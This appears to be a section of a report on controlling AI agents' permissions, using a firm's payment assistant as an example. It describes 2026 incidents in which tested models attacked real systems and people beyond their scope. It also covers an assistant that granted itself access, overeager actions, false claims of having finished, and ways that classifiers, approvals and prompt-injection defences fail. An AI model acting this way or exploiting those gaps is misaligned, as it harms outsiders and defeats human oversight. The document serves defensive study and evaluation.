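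An expiry time would have helped with the research model, which kept working after its target had shut down. A grant that expired with the target would have ended the model's permission. Expiry would have helped less with Mythos 5, which caused harm while its exercise was still under way.

None of these limits would have worked on the outside systems, which accepted the passwords and keys that the models had found. The operators of those systems had no reason to require a grant from Anthropic. An evaluator can therefore enforce a grant only on traffic leaving its own systems.

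### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asked all these organisations to commit to the practices and says it follows them too.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
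|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a connection only to the service that runs the model | An open path to outside systems |
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | A misconfiguration that nobody had noticed |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Agents looking elsewhere for a solution |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Prompts with no stated scope |
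| Phrase limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment | A false statement that there was no internet access |
| Monitor each run against its scope, alert a person and end the run if it goes outside | Harmful runs that continued for hours |

The second rule is the most important, because it tests whether the label is true. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the evaluation. The model should do this under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. If it gets out, it has to stop and report it. This should find weaknesses that a person reading the settings would miss.

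Checks before a run can't catch everything that changes during it, so live monitoring has to deal with those changes. The research model's target was working at the start and shut down a day later, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring.

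Some evaluations need internet access. For those, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go outside their scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. AISI (2026) said in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

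### Whether to tell a model its execution mode

In its rule on wording, Anthropic compares the claim "You do not have internet access" with the instruction "You should not access the internet." If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to infer that any website it can reach must be simulated. The instruction is still correct and still directs the model not to use the connection.

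The same reasoning counts against telling a model that its run is simulated. The statement may be false, and even if it is true, the model may treat it as permission to behave badly. Anthropic found that models in training sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

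The evidence is mixed on whether telling the model that a run is real makes it safer. In Anthropic's replays, a plain statement that a system was live stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. When AISI investigated its own incident, its researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

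Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

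When a single label covers the whole run, the model can also make exceptions to it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub was probably real. The agent still appears to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

There is better evidence for instructions about what a model may do. In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that describing the sandbox and adding six rules reduced boundary crossings by 68–96%. One rule told the model to stop and report if its task required access it hadn't been given. With these instructions, the newest models still crossed the boundary in at most about 2% of scenarios, but Mythos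 5 did so in almost a quarter.

The test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. In 43–67% of scenarios, the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so their caution may partly reflect that suspicion. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic also recommends technical limits on files and network access alongside such instructions.

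The firm should give the accounts assistant the same prompt in rehearsals and live runs. In that prompt, the firm can tell the assistant to treat every account as real, pay only the supplier named in the request, and stop and report if the payment service doesn't respond. These instructions don't reveal whether the run is a rehearsal, and they remain correct if someone connects a rehearsal to the real bank by mistake. The grant and the bank key must still limit the payment, in case the assistant wrongly guesses that it is in a rehearsal.

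## Approval of high-impact actions

A grant can permit the £420 payment and still require a person to confirm it before the enforcement point releases the call. If the firm asks for confirmation too rarely, bad payments go through unseen, but if it asks too often, its staff stop reading the requests.

### Which actions need approval

An action has high impact if it is hard to reverse, affects people outside the firm, could cost more than a set amount, or changes the permissions of a person or program. The firm can check each tool for these properties before any run. Ordinary code can then apply the results to each call without guessing why the model made it.

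| Tool | Hard to reverse | Affects outsiders | Costly | Changes permissions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | No | No | No | No | Allow |
| Read invoices | No | No | No | No | Allow |
| Send money | Yes | Yes | Up to the grant's limit | No | One person approves |
| Delete records | Yes, without a backup | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Two people approve |

These approval rules follow UT Austin's lecture slides and depend on an action's consequences and whether it can be reversed. An agent can read data and make reversible local changes automatically. Reversible changes to shared systems also run automatically, but they trigger a notice. Actions with consequential effects outside the organisation need one person's approval, and irreversible or destructive actions need approval from two people or an emergency procedure.

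Permission changes need their own test because the change itself may be free and easy to undo, while the harm comes from later calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check caught the mismatch. Deleting a record can also change permissions, because some records, such as a hold on a supplier, act as controls.

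Emails are harder to classify. UT Austin lists email among the effects that need a person's approval, because emails go to outsiders and can't be recalled. But most emails from an accounts assistant are harmless, such as a note confirming that an invoice has arrived, and asking a person to approve each one would make the important requests hard to spot.

The firm can solve this by splitting the email tool in two. One version sends a note with fixed wording and no attachment, once per invoice, to the address on file. It can run without approval because the model writes none of the text. The other accepts free text, attachments and new addresses. It needs approval because such an email could reveal confidential figures or promise a payment. The firm could also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that staff can cancel them, but this helps only if someone checks the emails during that time.

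### Approving one exact action

People often approve a goal and leave the agent to choose the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of software). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

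A sound approval covers one exact action. For the invoice, it works as follows:

1. The software prepares the payment without sending it. The request lists the paying account, the supplier's account from the firm's records, the amount, the invoice number and any conditions that must still hold, such as the invoice being unpaid.
2. The software computes a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
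3. The approver sees the whole request, including a preview of the payment if the bank offers one.
4. If the approver agrees, the software records the hash, the approver's identity, the time, an expiry and a random number that works only once. UT Austin's example expires after 15 minutes.
5. Just before sending the payment, the enforcement point recomputes the hash and compares it with the approved one. It also checks the expiry and the conditions, and marks the random number as used.
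6. Afterwards, the software saves the bank's reference and checks the firm's bank account to confirm that £420 went to the right place.

Suppose a member of staff approves the payment at 14:00. A request for £42,000 would fail because its hash would differ from that of the approved request. A second copy of the original request, sent at 14:05, would fail because the first had already used the random number. If the original request were sent at 14:16, it would fail because the approval had expired.

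A hash protects only the details that go into it. If the request identifies an invoice only by file name, somebody could replace the file after the approval. UT Austin's request to publish a quiz therefore includes a separate hash of the questions. The approver must also see the same details that the hash covers. If the screen shows the model's summary instead, the approver could agree to "pay the printer" without noticing that the account belongs to a stranger.

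Software teams already use a similar rule. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, approve proposed code changes. If someone later adds to the changes, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

When several payments are approved together, the system can hash the whole list or each payment separately. If it uses one hash for a list of twelve invoices, correcting one amount cancels all twelve approvals. If it hashes each payment separately, the other eleven can still go ahead.

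The check in step 6 matters because an approved action can still fail. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes an employee who is approved to view a dashboard but can't open it because of a missing licence. The agent should check what the employee's account can do, and report the approval and the result separately. Similarly, a bank may reject a payment that the firm has approved.

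### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

Vuppala's team tested an assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, even though nobody had attacked it. Such an agent might also press an approve button if it could reach one, as agents that control a signed-in user's browser often can.

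Approval should therefore require something the agent can't supply. Vuppala considers a signed-in session sufficient for some routine requests. For riskier ones, he recommends a biometric check or a passkey, a sign-in key that the person unlocks on their own device. The person should also send the approval directly to the approval service. If the service accepted text from the agent's context, the words "approved by the manager" in an invoice might count as approval.

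The agent must not be able to turn off the approval requirement either. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its own settings folder read-only by default, even when that folder is inside one where the agent can edit other files.

### What the run does while it waits

The 30-second payment token would expire before most people had read the request, so the policy engine should issue it after approval. While it waits, the assistant can read other invoices and prepare their payments. It should tell the member of staff that the payment is waiting for approval, and it must not report the invoice as paid or look for another way to pay it. If the wait is long, the run can end, because the software has stored the exact payment and can send it later without the model.

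According to UT Austin's slides, an unavailable approver should never count as permission, so a payment that needs approval doesn't go out if nobody answers. The slides recommend that a blocked action return the reason, the current state of the system and a newly prepared request, so that the next reviewer can decide quickly. A policy can also name a backup approver. Without such arrangements, work stops. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) notes that an interactive Codex session stalls at the first prompt if nobody is there to answer it.

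### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them, which develops when almost every request is harmless. Silverlock compares it to people's experience with User Account Control, a Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users approve them carelessly. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, they may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

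In a controlled study, a research company hired by Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding a real bank account may do better. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most of these prompts. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and the rate was low even at the start.

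Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python" (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

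The workload becomes impossible well before a company is very large. If a company runs its assistant 1,000 times a day, with 10 prompts per run and 30 seconds per prompt, the time required is

1,000 × 10 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

Answering 10,000 prompts a day would take more than ten reviewers, each working eight hours and answering 960 prompts. If ten of the day's prompts were dangerous and the reviewers refused 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did late in their sessions, they would stop one dangerous action every two days on average.

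### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026. Reading files and editing them within the project require no check. For most other calls, such as shell commands, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks anything doubtful. It then reconsiders the blocked calls, reasoning in writing before it decides.

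Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most needless interruptions but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

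In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. An approval tied to a hash avoids this error because a program checks it against the exact action, so nobody has to interpret what the user meant.

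In the controlled study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Data from real sessions is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the sessions.

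Ambiguous cases produced much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a test of 128 scenarios about running software services, in which it was unclear what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many risky changes went through as edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. The scenarios were unusually difficult, so the figure doesn't describe everyday use, but a request such as "pay the usual supplier" is ambiguous in the same way.

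### Codex's approval settings

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and who may approve going beyond that. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, lists three modes.

| Mode | What the agent can do alone | Who decides on anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Read and edit files in its workspace, run routine commands | The user |
| Auto-review | The same | A separate reviewing agent |
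| Full access | Edit any file on the computer and use the internet | Nobody |

The command-line version also lets users choose when Codex asks for approval. With "on-request", Codex prompts the user when the agent needs to leave its sandbox. "Granular" keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically refuses the rest. With "never", there are no prompts, so what the agent can do depends on the sandbox. It can only read in a read-only sandbox, but it can change anything if it has full access.

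Crosley reports that OpenAI removed a stricter option, "untrusted", on 20 August 2026. With this option, users were prompted before any command that could change something, even inside the workspace. Users can write a rule that triggers a prompt before a particular command, but according to OpenAI's documentation, these rules apply only to commands that run outside the sandbox.

Auto-review greatly reduces the number of prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from use within OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to step in only three times. In artificial tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection.

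The two companies' reviewers receive different evidence. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A forged invoice therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier can't determine whether an account number came from the invoice or the supplier records. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer receives relevant tool results and can look up more information. It could trace the account number to its source, but the forged invoice could mislead it.

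Both products limit repeated attempts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, Codex doesn't carry out the action. The coding agent from Snowflake, a data company, instead shows the user an ordinary prompt, according to its *Permission modes*.

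Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly, with 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any reviewer, the rates were 0.09% on average for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore comes from the models, so the test provides little evidence about which reviewer is better.

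### When a person should decide

UT Austin's scheme requires a person to approve every consequential effect outside the organisation. The main reason to doubt that this works is fatigue, since a tired reviewer may approve everything and so provide no protection. Payees and amounts may be easier to judge than the technical commands that testers read in Anthropic's study, and asking only about payments, once per run, would cut the company's 83 hours to about 8. But approving 1,000 similar payments a day would still be a full-time job, and the study doesn't show whether people would stay alert while doing it.

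Silverlock would involve people only in exceptions. A person approves the template for a type of task and the few high-risk actions that the policy reserves for human judgement. Everything else follows the run's fixed limits, and an urgent message can't pressure an approver into widening them. If 20 of the day's 1,000 payments were exceptions, one person could review them all in 100 minutes, at five minutes each.

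This approach misses harmful payments that look ordinary, because no person reviews them. For example, a supplier might bill the firm £420 for work it hadn't done. But someone approving 1,000 payments a day would probably miss that too, and the grant limits the loss to £420. The firm can also check a random sample of ordinary payments afterwards, which would reveal a supplier who did this repeatedly.

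An automatic reviewer requires the least human time. If the company's 10,000 prompts followed the pattern in OpenAI's example, about 42 would reach a person, and reviewing them would take 21 minutes. But the reviewer has to infer what the user agreed to, and an attacker may fool it. Trębacz and colleagues found such cases in their own tests, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Because every run uses the same reviewer, a trick that works in one run may work in all of them.

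Supporters reply that automatic review should be compared with how people actually behave, and in Anthropic's study the automatic reviewer did far better. This argument is convincing for shell commands that nobody reads, but less so for payments, which fixed rules can check without guessing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

For the accounts assistant, Silverlock's approach is the best of the three. Fixed rules can let a payment through when it matches an invoice staff have already confirmed. One person should approve the first payment to a new account, any change to a supplier's account number and any payment above the usual limit. Two people should approve deletions. An automatic reviewer may add to these approvals but not waive them.

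## What tests show about attacks stopped and work lost

A firm choosing among these controls needs to know how many attacks each one stops and how much ordinary work it blocks. Researchers usually measure both on simulated tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and clean utility is that share when nobody attacks. The two figures need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every call is safe from attack but also fails legitimate tasks such as paying an invoice.

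### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent work

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated services with 74 tools between them. Each service has invented data, a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals. One of the banking cases closely resembles the £420 invoice. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test runs like this:

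1. The benchmark loads the simulated bank and inserts the attacker's text into something the agent has to read for the task, such as the bill.
2. The agent reads the bill, so its context now holds both the payment details and the planted instruction.
3. The agent makes whatever calls it chooses, and the simulated bank carries them out.
4. Two short programs inspect the bank's records. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether it sent money to the attacker.

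Ordinary code scores the tests because planted text that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. If an agent pays the user's bill and also makes the payment the attacker wanted, the attack counts as a success.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same service. The first version had 629 pairs. The Workspace service later grew from 6 attacker goals to 14, which brought the total to 949.

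| Service | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

An attack can fail even when security is poor. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often follow the planted instruction but can't carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it is achievable.

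*InjecAgent* (2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. Of the attacks, 30 aim at direct harm and 32 at stealing data. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes direct-harm attacks as attempts to make the agent use a tool that immediately hurts the user, and data-stealing attacks as attempts to obtain private data and send it to the attacker. In InjecAgent, the model receives a prewritten tool reply that contains the attacker's instruction. This makes the benchmark simpler than AgentDojo, where the agent has to plan the task and find the information itself.

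### What AgentCap stopped and what it cost

*AgentCap* reports results for two models on both benchmarks. Its developers added 51 clean cases to InjecAgent to measure ordinary work.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with | Loss of clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
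| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Attack success falls sharply in every row. Chance can't explain a drop from about 433 successful attacks to about 48. The losses of clean utility are less certain because they come from few tasks. On AgentDojo, a loss of 3.1 points is three tasks out of 97, and 7.2 points is seven. Each condition ran once, and GPT-5.4 ran with random sampling, so another run could easily give a somewhat different loss.

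The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others put the attacker's value into an argument that the policy didn't bind to a trusted source. In the rest, the policy did bind the argument, but the value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The last two groups are mistakes in the policies, and GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, so its result of zero doesn't show that the policies had no gaps. GPT-5.4 probably didn't propose the calls that the policies would have wrongly allowed, and a different attack might have led it to propose them.

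AgentCap's developers also ran Progent, the system in which a model writes and updates the policy during the run. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of attacked ones. AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%, and let fewer attacks through. The developers explain that Progent's policies often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, so legitimate calls with other values failed.

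This comparison favours AgentCap because its developers knew the tasks and wrote its policies beforehand, while Progent had to generate each policy during the task. AgentCap's developers also had an interest in the result, although they used Progent's released software and gave both systems the same attacks.

### Results for the other systems

The next table adds results reported by Shi and colleagues for Progent, Li and colleagues for ToolFence, Liao and colleagues for TraceGrant, and Zheng and colleagues for IntentCap.

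| System | Agent's model | Benchmark version | Attack | Who wrote the policies | Attack success, without and with | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | AgentDojo 1.2.2, 949 cases | One fixed attack | Its developers, in advance | 45.63%, 5.09% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo 1.2.2, 949 cases | One fixed attack | Its developers, in advance | 33.23%, 0% | Down 7.2 points |
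| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo without two Travel attacks | Fixed | GPT-4o, before and during the run | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | AgentDojo, 629 cases | Average of six fixed attacks | GPT-4.1-mini, from the request | 21.2%, 0% | Down 2.0 points |
| TraceGrant | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDojo, 949 cases | Fixed, repeated three times | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the request | 9.64%, 0% | Down 4.6 points |
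| IntentCap | None | Recorded events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks | 3,746 replayed events | A language model | No rate; accepted no unsafe events | Not measured |

The IntentCap row can't be compared with the others because Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events through their checker instead of having an agent carry out tasks. The replay shows whether the checker refuses a forbidden call, but not how often an attack would succeed or how many tasks an agent would finish.

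The remaining rows can't be ranked either. Li and colleagues used the smaller set of cases and averaged the results of six attacks. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because anyone who controls the hotel's information could change it. Those two attacks make up 40 of the 949 cases, almost as many as the number that got past AgentCap with GPT-4o. Also, without protection, more than three times as many attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 as against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so AgentCap had far more to stop than TraceGrant.

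Shi and colleagues found a scoring error in the check for one Slack attack. The check looks for the attacker's call in the log and counts the attack as successful even if the policy blocked the call. They corrected those results by hand.

Comparing systems that one team has tested under the same conditions would be safer, but teams disagree about how well their rivals' systems work. Shi and colleagues found that Progent kept the agent's utility. When Liao and colleagues ran it, clean utility fell from 85.28% to 73.62%, and AgentCap's developers found a loss of about 13 points. CaMeL, which fixes the steps of a task in advance, lost about 23 points in Li and colleagues' test with Qwen3-max and 10 in Liao and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models and settings differed, which could explain the different results without any unfair testing. Even so, a firm should expect to lose more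 work than a system's own developers report.

### What most of the attacks require

AgentDojo tests the choice of tools better than it tests limits on how an agent uses them. Li and colleagues sorted the 629 original cases by comparing the tool calls the user's task needs with those the attack needs. In 524 cases, or 83%, the attack requires a tool that the user's task doesn't. Another 85 attacks can succeed with the task's own tools, for example by changing the payee of a payment. The other 20 don't involve a comparable tool call.

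A crude defence can therefore score well on stopping attacks. Li and colleagues tested one in which the model chooses its tools before starting and then can't use any others. With Qwen3-max, this cut attack success from 21.2% to 1.5%, but clean utility fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. ToolFence, a more elaborate system, stopped all the attacks and kept clean utility at 64.3%. Its main advantage on this benchmark was letting the agent do more of its work.

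Checks on arguments matter more in other tests. Agent Security Bench covers ten fields, including finance and healthcare. ToolFence allowed 5.1% of the benchmark's attacks on Llama 3.3 70B to succeed. When Li and colleagues removed the checks on where sensitive arguments came from, the rate rose to 24.0%, while utility under attack hardly changed. This result is more relevant than AgentDojo's overall score to the accounts assistant, whose ordinary work includes sending money.

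How much a policy service can add also depends on how well the model itself resists attacks. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without protection and 0.5% of the time with Progent. That reduction is still useful, but much smaller in absolute terms than the one for GPT-4o.

For this reason, the attack success rate can also understate an enforcement point's effect. When Liao and colleagues turned off TraceGrant's checks on individual calls, only 0.76% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, because the model rarely proposed a harmful call that would have worked. They then bypassed the model and sent 82 unauthorised calls to the enforcement point. The full system refused all of them, while the version without the checks refused 11.4%. The team wrote these calls to match the kinds of violation TraceGrant checks for, so the perfect score is unsurprising,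 but the difference between the two versions is still good evidence that the checks work when a model proposes a bad call.

### How much a zero proves

If the true attack success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 949 cases is (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹. This chance falls to 5% at the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)⁹⁴⁹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.3%

A result of zero successful attacks is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a firm that received 1,000 forged invoices would pay about three of them.

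The cases aren't independent, though, because they combine the same 97 tasks with the same 35 attacker goals. If a policy stops a goal in one task, it will probably stop it in many others. If all attacks with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would provide only 35 independent results, and the upper limit would rise to about 8%. The real limit lies between that and the limit for independent cases, and it applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

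A bigger concern is that AgentCap's developers wrote its policies using the benchmark's user tasks, along with the tools' formal descriptions. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's list of which tool each legitimate request needs. A firm has to write its policy before it sees the requests. The developers did freeze the policies before the tests. They also included no rules that matched the wording of particular attacks, which makes the security results more credible.

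The measured loss of utility is therefore probably lower than a firm would see on unfamiliar tasks. It would be fairer to write the policies from half the tasks and measure utility on the other half. The TraceGrant and ToolFence tests come closer to that standard, because a model writes each policy from a single request.

TraceGrant's results also show that checking policies beforehand can miss a gap. Two annotators wrote and verified a reference contract for each of the 97 tasks without seeing TraceGrant's contracts. Of TraceGrant's contracts, 92 matched the reference or were equivalent to it, five were too strict, and none was too permissive. But a later attack succeeded partly because a contract for adjusting a rent payment didn't restrict the recipient.

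In the Agent Security Bench cases that Liao and colleagues used, the attacker adds a tool and tries to make the agent use it. TraceGrant recorded the list of permitted tools before the benchmark added the attackers' tools, so it could refuse the added tools whatever the model did. Attack success fell from 85% to 0%. This result follows almost directly from the setup, so it confirms that a fixed list of tools works but adds little evidence about how well TraceGrant handles harder cases.

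### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but fails once attackers adapt to it. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence. Most of the results above, however, come from fixed attacks.

Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant against attacks designed around it, using 100 high-risk cases selected from AgentDojo. They assumed the attacker knew how the system worked and could read the contract for each task. Two attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had falsified payment details in a document that the user had told the agent to act on, which is the same weakness that a forged invoice exploits.

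With two successes in 100 cases, the true success rate for such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The checks on evidence and task steps issued an explicit refusal in only 12 of the 98 failed attacks. In 47, the agent never reached the high-risk action, and in 39 it reached the action but stayed within what the user had authorised. The model's behaviour may therefore have helped stop many of the attacks, and a model that was easier to mislead might have done worse. The test is stronger than a fixed benchmark, but the team was attacking its own system, and an outside team might have found more attacks that worked.

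Shi and colleagues also attacked the weakest part of Progent, its policy updates. They approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user. Three kinds of attack, including one that searched automatically for successful attacks, raised the success rate only slightly. None of the ordinary attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion. But they assumed that this reviewer understood the risks and would reject an attacker's address, and studies of approval fatigue suggest that real reviewers may be less reliable.

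Longer attacks were much more successful. AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark, spreads the attacker's text across several records, so that the harmful step becomes possible only after a series of legitimate ones. ToolFence cut the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, the best result of any defence Li and colleagues tested on those models. The attackers had prepared their text against a different model and couldn't revise it after seeing ToolFence's refusals. Attackers who could revise their text might succeed more often.

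Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to permissions that were too broad. Text spread over several records can make a harmful action look necessary for the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions then grants permission for it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark is designed to detect an agent that exceeds its task without being attacked. For example, the accounts assistant might delete a hold on a supplier so that it can make a payment. AgentDojo's security check tests whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and its utility check tests whether the agent completed the user's task, so both could miss the deletion. Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios measure whether a model chooses needlessly powerful tools, but they don't test the systems that would restrain the model.

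Liao and colleagues counted runs that broke the structured requirements of a task, whether or not an attack succeeded. The agent broke them in 42.4% of runs when it had only a written plan in its prompt, and in none under the full system. The requirements were in the same form as TraceGrant's contracts, though, so this partly measures whether the system follows its own rules. In 9.78% of runs under the full system, the model still claimed to have finished before it had.

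The benchmarks can't show whether an agent used the wrong execution mode either. All their tools are simulated, so an agent that ignored the mode in its grant would get the same score as one that obeyed it. A useful test would connect the agent to two copies of a service, label one simulated and the other live, and count the calls that reached the wrong copy. It could also give some runs a false or missing label, since the failures in 2026 came from a label that everybody believed.

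The scores also don't measure the work of writing and maintaining policies. AgentCap's developers wrote policies covering every AgentDojo tool, but *AgentCap* doesn't report how long this took. The benchmark's tools then stayed the same, whereas a firm's suppliers, software and staff change, and each change can make a policy too strict or too loose.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that agents complete less work when a policy can't be updated during a run. When they stopped ToolFence from adding permissions that its first plan had missed, utility under attack on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence at all. Attack success barely changed.

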